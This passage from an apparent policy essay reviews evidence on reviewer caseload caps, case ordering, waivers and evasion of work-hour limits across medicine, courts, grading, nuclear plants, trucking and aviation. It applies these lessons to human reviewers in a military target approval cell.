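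States may set stricter limits than the federal government. California had a limit of 80 slides when Paxton wrote, and New York has one now but proposes to drop it. New York State Department of Health's *Specialty Requirements by Category* (2026), published in August, gives the current and proposed rules. At present a screener may examine 80 cervical slides in 24 hours, or 100 slides of all kinds if no more than 80 are cervical. A laboratory director may raise the limit to 96 for a screener who does only cervical work and has a record of accuracy, and must notify the state. The proposal would raise the limit of 80 to 100 for everybody and end individual increases.

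The effect of the proposal depends on how many hours a screener spends examining slides. New York counts only that time, excluding breaks and other duties, and the new wording would write this into the standard. A screener who spends seven hours of an eight-hour shift at the microscope may now examine 70 cervical slides, and could examine 87 under the proposal. Someone with the highest individual limit can already examine 84, so the proposal would mainly raise the ceiling for screeners whose directors had never vouched for them. It would sensibly keep the requirement that laboratories reassess screeners every three months, instead of every six, during their first year with an imaging device.

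The state does not explain the change in its tables. Possible reasons are that it would simplify the rules and match the federal limit, and that screeners are scarce. But the published evidence on manual and image-assisted screening gives no particular reason to think that a limit of 80 was too low.

### Prescriptions and scans

Hospital pharmacists do similar work when they check the drug orders that doctors enter. *Frequency of and risk factors for medication errors by pharmacists during order verification* (Gorbach, Blanton and colleagues, 2015) analysed a year of records from a large hospital in Houston. Fifty pharmacists verified 1,887,751 orders, and the hospital recorded 92 errors, or 4.87 per 100,000 orders. The error rate rose with the number of orders a pharmacist verified in a shift, even after the researchers adjusted for other differences between shifts.

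On a busier shift, then, a pharmacist has more orders to get wrong and is more likely to get each one wrong. But recorded errors are too rare to set a precise cap from. At the average rate, a pharmacist who verified 300 orders a shift would have one recorded error in about 68 shifts. The count also leaves out errors that nobody noticed, and a hospital may well miss more of them when everyone is busy.

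More data are available on radiologists, who interpret X-rays and scans. Hanna, Lamoureux and colleagues (2018), in *Effect of Shift, Schedule, and Volume on Interpretive Accuracy*, examined 2.9 million examinations and found that serious errors were more common on longer shifts and on shifts with more examinations. These two effects are hard to separate because a longer shift normally contains more cases. A hospital that wanted to reduce errors could not tell from this alone whether to shorten shifts or assign fewer cases.

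*The Effect of Faster Reporting Speed for Imaging Studies on the Number of Misses and Interpretation Errors* (Sokolovskaya, Shinde and colleagues, 2015) reports an experiment that varied only the time per case. Five radiologists each read 12 CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis at their normal speed and 12 at about twice that speed. They missed something important in 6 of the 60 scans at normal speed and in 16 of the 60 at the faster speed. The study is small, and the radiologists knew they were being hurried, but it has the same structure as Elsheikh's and its result points the same way. Tiredness is unlikely to explain the extra misses, because each radiologist read only a dozen scans at each speed.

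### What a cap fixes and what it leaves open

If a reviewer works the full H hours, a cap of N cases guarantees an average of at least H/N hours per case. For 100 slides in eight hours, that is 4.8 minutes per slide. But a screener could still spend two minutes on each of the first 80 slides and 16 minutes on each of the last 20, and the log would show 100 slides in 480 minutes, the same as if the time had been spread evenly.

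A minimum review time of m per case also sets a cap, because nobody can decide more than H/m cases in H hours. But unlike a cap alone, it can stop reviewers from moving quickly through easy cases to save time for hard ones, as a good reviewer should. The uneven screener in the example may have been doing just that. A minimum long enough for hard cases wastes time on easy ones, and one short enough for easy cases doesn't help with the hard ones. The fastest screener in the FDA's study had a median of 46 seconds and was as accurate as anybody, so a two-minute minimum would have slowed that person down for no gain. A timer also can't detect whether the reviewer is looking at the case.

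The cytology rules suggest a middle course of capping the total caseload, weighting each case by the work it needs, and requiring closer review of a set share of cases. The weights have to come from times measured over full working days, and someone has to check the cases that reviewers cleared as well as those they flagged.

A target approval cell could adapt this, though nobody has published a trial of it. A nomination that a reviewer decides from the file alone might count as one, and a nomination that needs fresh imagery or a second estimate of civilian harm might count as three. If opening the file, checking the lists of protected sites and recording the decision take four minutes, a rise from 60 nominations in an eight-hour shift to 100 would cut the time for judging each one from four minutes to 48 seconds, before any breaks. The cell would also need to set a minimum share of nominations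 that get the fuller check, because Levi's screeners halved the share they checked fully while staying within their limit.

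## Changing the order of cases

A cap limits how many cases a reviewer judges in a day but doesn't set their order. Most queues are sorted by date, alphabet, district or a software score. If one kind of case always comes last, reviewers always judge it at the end of a session.

Shuffling the queue stops the same kind of case from always coming up when reviewers are tired, though it does not make them less tired. It also lets a supervisor measure errors by place in the queue.

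Suppose a reviewer checks 60 target nominations in a batch, 20 each from a northern, a central and a southern district, in that order. Six are flawed, two from each district. The reviewer misses 10 per cent of the flawed nominations in the first third of the batch, 20 per cent in the second and 30 per cent in the last. The table shows how many flawed nominations the reviewer misses in 100 such batches. All the figures are invented.

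| District | One reviewer, sorted | One reviewer, shuffled | Two reviewers, same sorted order | Two reviewers, opposite orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 20 | 40 | 2 | 6 |
| Centre | 40 | 40 | 8 | 8 |
| South | 60 | 40 | 18 | 6 |
| All | 120 | 120 | 28 | 20 |

With one reviewer, the total is 120 whether or not the cases are shuffled, but shuffling stops the south from suffering three times as many errors as the north. It also helps the supervisor. With the sorted queue, she can see that the reviewer missed 30 per cent of the flawed southern nominations, but not whether those cases were harder or just came late in the queue. Once the software has shuffled the batches, she can count misses separately by district and by place in the queue.

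A supervisor who knows which mistakes are worst can do better than shuffling by putting the cases where they could occur first. If a wrong approval kills four people in the south and one person elsewhere, reviewing the south last leads to 300 deaths over the 100 batches, shuffling leads to 240, and reviewing the south first leads to 180.

The last two columns assume that a flawed nomination gets through only if both reviewers miss it, and that one reviewer's misses do not depend on the other's. If m is the average miss rate and V is the variance of the miss rate across places in the queue, the chance that both miss a flawed case is:

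same order: m² + V

opposite orders: m² − V

The second formula is exact when the miss rate rises in a straight line. Here m is 0.2 and V is about 0.0067, so having the two reviewers work in opposite orders cuts the joint misses from 28 to 20. In practice the gain would be smaller, because both reviewers tend to miss the same hard cases. If the miss rate does not change through the batch, V is zero and changing the order has no benefit.

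### Reading mammograms backwards

English breast screening was well suited to testing opposite orders. Two specialists read each woman's X-ray images, and a third reader or a panel settles disagreements. Both readers normally went through a batch in the same order. In *Fatigue and performance in interpreting breast screening mammograms* (2012), Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues had found that readers at one centre recalled more women for further tests in the first ten cases after a break than in the next ten.

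*Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016) reports a randomized trial that ran for a year at each of 46 centres. The screening software randomly chose the order of each batch just before a reader opened it. The two readers worked in opposite orders for half the batches and in the same order for the other half. In some of the same-order batches both readers worked backwards, so a reader who noticed the reversal could not tell which group the batch was in. Records from eight centres had suggested that readers might find one extra cancer for every 2,000 women by working in opposite orders.

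| | Opposite orders | Same order |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 596,642 | 597,505 |
| Cancers detected | 5,272 (0.88%) | 5,212 (0.87%) |
| Women recalled for tests | 4.14% | 4.17% |
| Readers disagreed | 3.43% | 3.48% |

The trial covered 360 readers and 37,688 batches, typically of about 35 women. No difference was larger than chance would produce. The confidence interval for cancer detection runs from two fewer to four more cancers per 10,000 women, which excludes the hoped-for gain of five. Reversing the order did not help with younger women, whose denser breasts are harder to read, or with the first and last five cases in a batch, where any difference in alertness should have been greatest. The disagreement rate is also evidence against the idea, because it should have risen if fresh readers were catching what tired colleagues had missed.

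The trial had flaws, but they probably do not explain the result. About 13 per cent of the women in the opposite-order group did not have their cases read in the order the software had chosen, often because readers overrode it. At 30 of the 46 centres, the second reader could easily see the first reader's decision, but opposite orders also made no difference at the 16 centres that hid it.

A reader's chance of detecting a cancer was almost the same at the 40th case as at the first, so V was close to zero. The share of women whom a reader wanted to recall fell from 6.4 per cent at the start of a batch to 4.6 per cent at the 40th case, but this fall did not appear in the comparison between groups. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that two readers who are both quick to recall may still pick different women, in which case reversing the order would change who is recalled but not how many.

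### Two hundred cases without a break

A batch of 40 takes only 20 to 30 minutes, so the trial provided little evidence about long sessions. But readers often worked through several batches in a row, and the software had recorded the time of every decision. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) used those times to count how many women each reader had examined since their last break of at least 20 minutes. They also added cancers that caused symptoms within three years, to estimate how many the readers had missed.

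Over sessions of up to 200 women, neither the cancer detection rate nor the share of cancers caught changed significantly. The recall rate fell from 4.66 per cent at the start to 3.24 per cent at the 200th woman, mostly because readers raised fewer false alarms. Time per case also fell, from 74 seconds to 55. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues attribute these changes mainly to a higher decision threshold. The readers probably began with a threshold so low that raising it mostly spared healthy women further tests.

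Readers did not find more cancers when batches were reversed, but the reversal helped explain why recalls fell. If the women at the end of a batch had been healthier, recalls would have fallen for a reader going forwards and risen for one going backwards. They fell for both, so the cause was the reader's place in the session. The two papers are consistent, because reading in opposite orders could only have caught cancers that readers missed because the cases came late in a session, and there were few or none of those.

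The 2024 model for England does not rule out a small fall in cancer detection as a reader works through more cases. The odds of detecting a cancer changed by a factor of 0.998 for every five further women, with a confidence interval from 0.994 to 1.0008. Over 200 women, the odds would fall by about 8 per cent, with an interval from a fall of 21 per cent to a rise of 3 per cent. Over 100 women, they would fall by about 4 per cent, and recalls fell by 21 per cent. A Norwegian study of 610,104 women, which the paper reviews, found that detection fell by 5 per cent over the first 100 cases and false alarms by 19 per cent. The two studies drew different conclusions about detection from similar figures.

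The English readers were specialists who had to read at least 5,000 cases a year, worked at their own pace and chose their own breaks. *Fatigue in radiology* describes a less reassuring study, by Ruutiainen and colleagues, of ten trainee radiologists on shifts of more than ten hours. The rate of serious discrepancies between their first reports and the final ones rose from 1 to 2 per cent in the last two hours. Over a shift that long, V may not be zero, and the order of cases could matter.

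A target approval cell could not assume that its reviewers would drift as harmlessly as the mammogram readers. When mammogram readers become less inclined to send women for more tests, the tests avoided are mostly unnecessary. Reviewers in a cell who drifted the same way would object to fewer nominations, and nobody has measured which objections reviewers stop making late in a session.

### The hungry judges

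The best-known claim about the order of cases comes from *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011), which analysed 1,112 rulings that eight judges on Israeli parole boards made over 50 days. Two food breaks divided each day into three sessions. Within each session, the share of rulings in the prisoner's favour fell from about 65 per cent to nearly zero, then returned to about 65 per cent after the break. Danziger and colleagues suggested that repeated decisions wear judges down until they take the easier course of refusing.

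That conclusion requires the order of cases to be unrelated to their merits. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011), in *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions*, doubted this. They examined the original data and 227 decisions from 12 further hearing days, and interviewed people who took part. According to Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, they learned that prisoners without a lawyer usually went last in each session and were less likely to get parole. Judges might also try to finish all the cases from one prison before a break. Danziger and his co-authors replied that the decline remained after they accounted for whether prisoners had lawyers, but Glöckner points out that they did not report whether it was as steep.

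His own simulation shows how scheduling can produce a decline even when cases arrive in random order. Favourable rulings took 7.4 minutes on average, and the others took 5.2. The simulated judge made no mistakes and never tired, and 36 per cent of the cases deserved a favourable ruling. The judge had about an hour per session and put off any case that would run over. With five minutes left, only 12 per cent of the favourable cases would still fit, compared with 46 per cent of the others. About 13 per cent of the cases the judge could still hear would therefore end favourably, instead of 36 per cent. The postponed cases, which tended to be favourable, then opened the next session and raised its rate.

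The simulated decline looked much like the real one but started from about 45 per cent, and it required the judge to guess which cases would be long. Without such guesses, a smaller decline of about 15 points appeared, because the original analysis had dropped the last 5 per cent of cases in each session. Glöckner concludes that scheduling explains much but not all of the pattern, and the high approval rate at the start of each day remains hard to explain by scheduling.

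In *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025) collected 804 more rulings from the same setting. Two of the four authors had worked on the original study. Approvals fell from about 60 per cent to about 30, a much weaker decline than in the original study. The decline persisted both among prisoners with lawyers and among those without, and there was little sign that judges caused it by aiming for a fixed session length.

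The dispute remains hard to settle because nobody drew the order by lot and kept a record. According to the 2011 paper, the order depended almost entirely on when each prisoner's lawyer arrived. The people Weinshall-Margel and Shapard interviewed described cases grouped by prison, with unrepresented prisoners last. Meier and colleagues cite officials who said the prison service set the order randomly, although traffic could delay the vans. In the English trial, software drew the order at random and recorded it, so the researchers did not have to rely on anyone's account of it.

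Legal writers cite the hungry judges finding to argue for automated decision aids, but Chatziathanasiou (2022) objects in *Beware the Lure of Narratives* that the evidence for the effect is too doubtful to support this. Anyone who proposes software for target approval because people get tired should expect the same objection.

### Marking from A to Z

Marking at universities in the United States provides a much larger set of cases that arrive in a fixed order. Many teachers there mark work in Canvas, which sorts submissions by surname unless the teacher changes the setting, according to the public broadcaster KQED. *30 Million Canvas Grading Records Reveal Widespread Sequential Bias* (Pei, Wang and Li, 2023) analyses more than 30 million marks from one large public university.

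Work that teachers marked later in the sequence received lower marks. According to Wang's summary of the study, it also received more negative and less polite comments, and the marking was worse. FOX 7 Austin's *Study finds lower grades given to students with surnames later* reports that students whose surnames began with A to E gained about 0.3 points out of 100, while those late in the alphabet lost about 0.3. ScienceAlert's *Your initials could seriously impact the grade you receive for an assignment* reports that the effect was larger in the humanities and social sciences than in engineering, science and medicine, possibly because essays leave more room for interpretation.

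A gap of 0.6 points would rarely change a grade on one assignment, but with alphabetical order a student called Zimmerman loses the points every time. A shuffled order would spread the loss across the class, and over a year it would roughly cancel out, though the teacher would still mark the last scripts worse than the first. Boston College advises its teachers to mark in alphabetical order for one assignment, in reverse for the next, and from the middle of the alphabet for the third. This is fairer than always using alphabetical order. Alternating only between forward and reverse would never put the middle of the alphabet first.

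### Ways to arrange a queue

A full shuffle suits a closed batch in which no case is more urgent than another, such as a week's deliberate nominations. It would be especially useful where software ranks its nominations by confidence. A reviewer who works down such a list sees a long run of sound nominations and learns to expect nothing wrong before reaching the doubtful ones. The baggage screeners in Buser's study adjusted their thresholds to the share of dangerous bags they had experienced, and a reviewer might similarly adjust to the share of unsound nominations.

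Shuffling has a drawback, because reviewers understand related cases better together. Two nominations for the same building should stay together, so the software would have to shuffle groups of linked cases. Some readers in the English trial found reversed batches more awkward because they also had to reverse the paperwork. If reviewers can rearrange the queue, it will also drift out of random order. The software should record every change, as it did in the trial, since a reviewer who saves hard cases for later would undo both benefits of the shuffle.

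When some cases are more urgent, the software can sort the queue into priority bands and shuffle within each. *Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue* describes a partial parallel at a bank, where an electronic system sorted loan applications by size and assigned them at random among credit officers of matching seniority. The officers then worked through their queues in sequence. The researchers used later repayment rates to check whether applications decided at different times of day differed in risk. A targeting cell has no equally simple outcome to check against.

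Bands protect the urgent cases but make missed flaws more likely in the rest. If 12 of the 60 nominations in the invented batch were urgent and always came first, the reviewer would miss 10 per cent of the flawed urgent cases and 22.5 per cent of the flawed cases among the other 48. When nothing urgent was waiting, a cell that used bands would need to start some sessions with the lowest band, or those cases would never get a fresh reviewer.

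Using opposite orders requires paying for a second reviewer, who provides most of the benefit. In the invented example, adding a second reviewer reduces the misses from 120 to 28 even when both use the same order, and reversing one reviewer's order prevents only eight more. If the second reviewer sees the first one's decision, the chance of independent error is lost. A cell that already has two reviewers might as well use opposite orders, since doing so costs almost nothing, but the English trial gives no reason to expect much from them.

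### Test cases at random places

Shuffling cases shows where errors fall only if someone later finds out which decisions were wrong. The mammogram researchers waited three years for missed cancers to appear. Target approval has no equivalent of a cancer registry, so a cell would have to plant nominations whose correct answers it already knew. Airports test screeners this way with projected images of weapons. In a radar study that the 2024 paper cites, researchers mixed simulated data into live air traffic and found no decline in performance among 16 operators.

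The planted, or seeded, cases have to appear at random points in a batch. If they always came near the start, they would test only fresh reviewers, and if they came at regular intervals, reviewers would learn to spot them. Some must be sound and some flawed, so that the cell can tell a loss of sensitivity from a rising threshold. Planting too many flawed cases would also distort the results, because reviewers who keep meeting flawed nominations will look harder for them.

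A cell would need many seeds to detect a decline. It would need about 200 flawed seeds in the first third of batches and 200 in the last third to have the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the miss rate from 10 to 20 per cent. With two flawed seeds per batch, placed equally often in each third, that means 300 batches. At a batch a day, one reviewer would need 300 working days, which is well over a year, but 20 reviewers would need only 15. Seeds could therefore show fairly quickly whether a cell as a whole gets worse through a session, but not whether one reviewer does.

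A planted nomination could lead to a real attack if a reviewer approves it, whereas a baggage screener who misses a fictional weapon in an X-ray image is told it was a test. A cell's software would have to stop every approved planted nomination before it reached anyone who could order an attack, and keep staff from sending a drone to look at a target that does not exist. If the software cannot do both reliably, the cell should run the test cases in a separate training queue, although reviewers there would know they are being tested and may behave differently.

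### When a case cannot wait

Shuffling the queue can harm cases that cannot wait an hour. Suppose one of the 60 nominations is for a rocket launcher that will move in 20 minutes, and each case takes four minutes. Only the first five cases will be finished in time, so a full shuffle gives the launcher a one-in-twelve chance of being reviewed before it moves. Time-sensitive targets therefore have to go to the front of the queue, as emergency scans do in a hospital. Shuffling within bands works only for cases that can wait at least as long as their band takes to clear.

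Other reviewers cannot reorder their cases. An air traffic controller has to handle aircraft in the order they come into conflict, and an analyst watching a live drone feed cannot change the order of events. Baggage X-ray screeners see bags in the order passengers arrive, which is probably close enough to random already. Of the four methods, only seeded cases remain available for these jobs. In dynamic targeting, even those would have to be rare, because a reviewer with only minutes to decide cannot spare four minutes for a test.

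## Waivers, evasion and side effects

An employer whose staff can no longer cover the work within a limit can ask permission to exceed it, give each person on duty more cases, or leave people to hurry. If that isn't enough, it may fail to cover the work and ask the regulator to suspend the rule. These four responses have been documented, in that order, at American nuclear plants, in American hospitals, among American truckers and at an Indian airline.

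### Permission to exceed: American nuclear plants

In 1982 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American nuclear plants, advised them to keep shifts to 16 hours and leave at least eight hours between shifts. *Managing Nuclear Worker Fatigue* (Lochbaum, 2017) points out that the NRC could not enforce this advice. Lochbaum wrote for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a frequent critic of the NRC, which had found workers at one plant logging more than 50,000 overtime hours in a year. *NRC Feeling Heat on Fire Safety*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, reports that after the attacks of September 2001, plant guards worked 60 to 72 hours a week until the NRC ordered a stop to it.

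Binding rules for operators, maintenance staff and guards followed in 2008. Under the current text, in eCFR's *Work hours*, nobody may work more than 16 hours in any 24, 26 in any 48, or 72 in any seven days. Workers must have at least ten hours off between shifts, or eight when a crew is changing schedules, and at least 34 consecutive hours off in any nine days. Breaks during a shift count as work unless the employee has a real opportunity and a suitable place to sleep. Plants must also give people a minimum number of days off, which varies by job. The table shows the minimum for people on 12-hour shifts and the average weekly hours it allows.

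| Job | Normal days off | Average week | Days off early in a reactor outage | Average week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operators | 2.5 a week | 54 hours | 3 in 15 days | 67 hours |
| Maintenance staff | 2 a week | 60 hours | 1 in 7 days | 72 hours |
| Guards | 3 a week | 48 hours | 4 in 15 days | 62 hours |

The looser figures apply for the first 60 days of an outage, when a plant shuts a reactor for refuelling or repairs and has the most work to do. Guards normally have the strictest rules, but plants may replace the days-off rule with an average of no more than 54 hours a week for everybody. This option allows guards on 12-hour shifts to work six more hours a week. During the first 60 days of an increased threat, neither the days-off rule nor the 54-hour average applies to guards. They could then work 72 hours a week, the top of the range that led the NRC to step in after 2001.

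To exceed a limit outside these built-in exceptions, a plant needs a waiver, which is a recorded permission for a particular instance. eCFR's *Waivers and exceptions* sets out the procedure. Suppose a control-room operator works from 07:00 to 19:00 on Monday and again on Tuesday. Her relief on Tuesday evening calls in sick, and a replacement cannot arrive until 23:00. If she stays, she will work 16 hours in 24, which is allowed. But she will reach the limit of 26 hours in 48 at 21:00, so the last two hours need a waiver.

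An operations shift manager, or a senior site manager with authority to sign, must first determine that the waiver is necessary to prevent or reduce a condition adverse to safety. A shortage of operators in the control room would presumably qualify, but saving money would not. A guard's waiver would have to be necessary to keep the site secure.

A supervisor then has to assess the operator face to face, no more than four hours before the extra work begins, so no earlier than 17:00. The supervisor must have had fatigue training and must normally be qualified to direct her work. The assessment has to cover her hours over at least the past 14 days, the time of night, what could go wrong if she slowed down, and whether she should work under any special conditions. NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Managing Fatigue* treats the result of the assessment as a separate condition, so the plant's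 need for her is not enough.

Finally, the plant has to record the circumstances, the work and hours that the waiver covers, and the reasons for both decisions. If the operator leaves at 23:00 and is due back at 07:00 on Wednesday, she will have only eight hours off. She must start at 09:00 instead, or the plant must go through the whole process again.

Once a year the plant must review everyone who received more than one waiver and use the waivers and hours worked to judge whether it has enough staff. Until now it has also had to report its waivers to the NRC. The procedure's main weakness is that the managers who need to fill the shift also decide whether the operator is fit to work it.

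Waivers have nevertheless become rare. Lochbaum cites an analysis by the NRC's research office, which found that in 2000 some plants issued more than 7,500 waivers of the old guidelines a year, and about a third of plants issued more than 1,000. Under the new rule, all the operating reactors together had 3,800 waivers in 2010 and 338 in 2015. The Grand Gulf plant in Mississippi had the most in 2015, with 69, but 54 of those were for an exercise in which mock attackers test the guards.

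The drop after 2000 is partly because the new limits applied only to people doing safety-related work, so other staff no longer needed waivers, as NRC's *10 CFR 26, Final Rule, Reg Analysis, Appendix 3* explains. The fall of 91 per cent between 2010 and 2015 is more impressive because the same people were covered throughout, though the 54-hour option, which the NRC added in 2011, may have replaced some waivers. Lochbaum thinks plants learned to schedule within the rule. His organization had campaigned against the old system, so his approval carries some weight. But the counts measure only how often plants broke a limit with permission, not whether operators were more alert or made fewer mistakes.

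The NRC estimated that the stricter waiver rules would cost a net $1,087 a week with a plant running and $25,689 a week during a shutdown, roughly 24 times as much. A regulator that allowed waivers on grounds of cost would get most of its requests during shutdowns.

### A proposal to stop reporting waivers

In June 2026 the NRC (2026) proposed ending the annual waiver reports. It argued that the small and falling number of waivers shows that the limits work, and that plants would still keep the records for inspectors. Ending the reports would save some paperwork, but the reports may help keep the numbers low, because managers know the regulator will see their plant's total. Outsiders would also lose the figures that Lochbaum relied on.

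The same proposal would let plants replace the normal limits with alternative fatigue controls for up to 60 days when staff have to stay on site because of a severe storm, an epidemic or a similar external event. It follows the NRC's practice during the COVID-19 pandemic of offering exemptions, on request, to plants that managed fatigue by other means. Power Magazine's *Seven Nuclear Plants Get COVID-19–Related NRC Work-Hour Exemptions* describes the first exemptions. Under the proposal, a plant would need to apply only if it wanted more than 60 days. More plants could also have a supervisor assess a tired employee by video, provided a trained person was in the room. The comment period closed on 27 July 2026, and the NRC had apparently not issued a final rule by early October.

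Neither change would alter the ordinary hour limits, but together they would make it easier for managers to exceed a limit and harder for the public to see when that happens.

### More patients per doctor: the hospital trials

In American hospitals, residents, who are doctors in training, may work at most 80 hours a week on average. From 2011 to 2017, first-year residents could not work more than 16 hours at a stretch. Two large randomized trials tested what happened when programmes loosened the limits on shift length and time off but kept the 80-hour limit.

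*National Cluster-Randomized Trial of Duty-Hour Flexibility in Surgical Training* (Bilimoria and colleagues, 2016) reports on the FIRST trial, which covered 117 surgical programmes and 138,691 patients. Under the flexible rules, 9.1 per cent of patients died or had a serious complication, against 9.0 per cent under the standard rules. Residents on standard rules more often said they had left during an operation (13 against 7 per cent) or handed over a patient with an unresolved problem (46 against 32 per cent). *Patient Safety Outcomes under Flexible and Standard Resident Duty-Hour Rules* (Silber and colleagues, 2019) reports on the iCOMPARE trial of 63 internal medicine programmes. In the trial year, 12.5 per cent of patients in the flexible programmes died within 30 days, against 12.2 per cent in the standard ones, and the flexible rules met the trial's test for being no worse than the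 standard rules.

Neither trial found that long shifts harmed patients, but death and serious complications are blunt measures, since staff catch most errors before they kill anyone. The 16-hour limit may also have improved residents' sleep less than intended. *The impact of shortening shifts of physicians during their residency on patients*, a systematic review, cites Basner and colleagues, who found no difference in chronic sleep loss, sleepiness or alertness between residents on shorter and longer shifts.

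*Effect on Patient Safety of a Resident Physician Schedule without 24-Hour Shifts* (Landrigan, Rahman and colleagues, 2020) reports the ROSTERS trial, which compared two schedules for residents in children's intensive care units at six hospitals. One included shifts of 24 hours or more, and the other rotated residents through day and night shifts of at most 16 hours. Each hospital used both schedules, in random order. Observers counted serious errors by following residents at work and reading patients' charts.

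The trial had a strong rationale, and the systematic review reports that Rahman and colleagues found fewer lapses of attention and less sleepiness among paediatric residents on the shorter shifts. Yet those residents made serious errors at a higher rate. Physician's Weekly gives totals of 1,723 serious errors on the shorter shifts and 1,268 on the longer ones, or 97.1 against 79.0 per 1,000 patient-days, which is 23 per cent higher. After statistical adjustment the rate was 53 per cent higher, with a confidence interval from 37 to 72 per cent, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size.

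Caseload is the main suspected cause of the added errors. Residents on the shorter shifts worked fewer hours, and the hospitals did not add enough staff to make up for it, so the average number of patients per resident rose by 31 per cent, from 6.7 to 8.8 (Medical Xpress, 2020). Errors fell at one hospital, stayed about level at two and rose at three. Those three had the most patients per resident before the trial began. In Brigham and Women's Hospital's *Randomized trial of shorter work shifts traces error rates to high numbers*, Charles Czeisler, one of the investigators, says that one site had four or five patients per resident at the start and another had ten. An increase of 25 per cent would leave the first with about six and the second with more than 12, which he calls "a breaking point".

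When the researchers adjusted for the number of patients per resident, the shorter shifts were no longer associated with more errors. *Formal guidelines from an expert panel*, French recommendations on staffing intensive care units, interprets this as no difference between the schedules. That is correct when comparing 16-hour and 24-hour shifts for doctors with the same number of patients. But the new schedule itself gave residents more patients. If a hospital shortens shifts without hiring, its residents will also have more patients, so the unadjusted result is the relevant one.

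The adjustment has its own limit, because the researchers randomized schedules, not caseloads. Hospitals with many patients per resident may differ in other ways, such as having sicker patients or fewer senior doctors. An earlier trial at Brigham and Women's Hospital avoided this problem by holding residents' workload constant, and it favoured shorter shifts. The hospital says residents made 36 per cent fewer errors without 24-hour shifts. The original 2004 figures were 136.0 serious errors per 1,000 patient-days on the old schedule and 100.1 on the new one. The old schedule had 36 per cent more errors than the new one, so the reduction was 26 per cent. That is still a large benefit, though it comes from one hospital.

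The same arithmetic would apply to a target approval cell. If it cut shifts from 12 hours to eight without adding staff, it would have a third fewer reviewers on duty at any time, and each would receive 50 percent more nominations per hour.

### Driving faster: truckers and electronic logs

American freight truck drivers may drive for at most 11 hours after ten hours off, and only within 14 hours of starting work. For decades they recorded their hours in paper logbooks, which were easy to falsify. A driver who had waited three hours at a warehouse could write that he had been asleep. Since December 2017, federal law has required most long-distance drivers to use an electronic device that connects to the engine and records when the truck moves. From April 2018, inspectors could order trucks without the device off the road.

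*Unintended Responses to IT-Enabled Monitoring* (Scott, Balthrop and Miller, 2021) used federal inspection and crash records to study the change. Most large carriers had installed such devices before the law required it, so the study could compare them with small carriers, which the law affected much more. Small carriers' drivers broke the hours rules less often once enforcement began, but their crashes did not fall, and inspectors cited them more often for unsafe driving such as speeding. An early version of the study, from 2019, estimated that crashes rose 11.6 per cent for drivers who owned a single truck and 9 per cent for companies with two to 20 trucks.

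The likely reason is that the device fixed the time available without changing the distance. A driver with 600 miles to cover might spend five hours of the 14 waiting and loading. With a paper log, he could hide one of those hours, drive for ten and average 60 miles an hour. With an electronic log, he has nine hours left and must average 67. Many drivers are paid by the mile, so arriving late or covering less ground also costs them money.

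The study was not an experiment, and small carriers may have differed from large ones in other ways. Demand for trucking was also unusually strong in 2018, which could have encouraged speeding, although large carriers faced the same market. Another possible explanation for the crash figures is that breaking the hours rules causes fewer crashes than regulators assumed, so better compliance prevented few. Either way, the records showed better compliance with the hours rules, which was all they measured.

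Levi's cytology screeners also hurried while staying within their cap. An hours log would not have shown any of this hurrying. For target reviewers, the comparable signs of hurry would be spending less time on each nomination and asking for fresh imagery less often.

### Too few pilots: IndiGo in December 2025

In January 2024 India's aviation regulator, the Directorate General of Civil Aviation (DGCA), published stricter rest rules for pilots, then postponed them when airlines objected. After pilots went to court, the DGCA phased the rules in. From July 2025, pilots' weekly rest rose from 36 consecutive hours to 48. From 1 November, the official night period ended at 06:00 instead of 05:00, and a pilot could make only two night landings a week, down from six.

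The second change hit IndiGo hardest, because it flies late into the night and early in the morning. It had also scheduled about 6 per cent more flights for the winter than for the summer. In November the airline cancelled 1,232 flights, 755 of them because of crew shortages and the new limits. Between 3 and 5 December it cancelled another 2,507, more than 1,000 of them on 5 December, and stranded or delayed more than 300,000 passengers.

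The shortage behind this was small. According to Indian press reports at the time, IndiGo needed 2,422 captains under the new rules and had 2,357, a gap of less than 3 per cent, while it had slightly more first officers than it needed. An airline can usually cover such a gap with reserves, but IndiGo planned so tightly that it had few. Once some flights ran late, their crews reached their limits and could not operate the next ones.

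On 5 December the DGCA exempted IndiGo from the new night rules until 10 February 2026. For all airlines, it also withdrew a clause that stopped them from counting a pilot's leave as weekly rest. IndiGo, the largest airline, had failed to prepare for the night rules. Its pilots lost their protection for two months, while competitors that had prepared still had to follow the rules. Pilots' unions objected that this rewarded the failure. The regulator had little choice once passengers were sleeping on airport floors, so an operator that everybody depends on can often get a limit suspended instead of having to break it.

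The DGCA then ordered IndiGo to cut its schedule by 10 per cent. In January 2026 its inquiry blamed an excessive drive to maximise the use of crews and aircraft, poor preparation for the rules, and weak software and management. It fined the airline 222 million rupees (about $2.4 million), which is little for a company of that size. IndiGo told the regulator that month that it would have 2,400 captains when the exemption ended and would need 2,280. The requirement had fallen by 142 since December, against a gain of only 43 captains, so most of the improvement evidently came from flying less.

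### Conditions under which the limits held

Automatic records made it harder to cheat. Truck drivers broke the hours rules less often once a device kept the log, whereas American air traffic facilities, whose scheduling software does little to block illegal shifts, breached their fatigue rules thousands of times in 2024. But when only hours are logged, employers have reason to squeeze more work into each hour, so the records should also include time per case and, ideally, errors. A target approval cell that works on one software platform would probably collect hours and time per case without extra effort.

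Waivers stayed rare at nuclear plants, where a manager must sign each one, a supervisor must interview the employee, and both must give reasons that an inspector can read. The NRC did not test these requirements separately, so nobody knows which deters managers most. Waivers that are easy to grant are nearly certain to become routine, as the 7,500 a year at some plants in 2000 suggest. India's exemption had the opposite fault of covering a whole airline at once. Waivers for one pilot and one night would have made somebody decide each time whether the flight was worth the risk.

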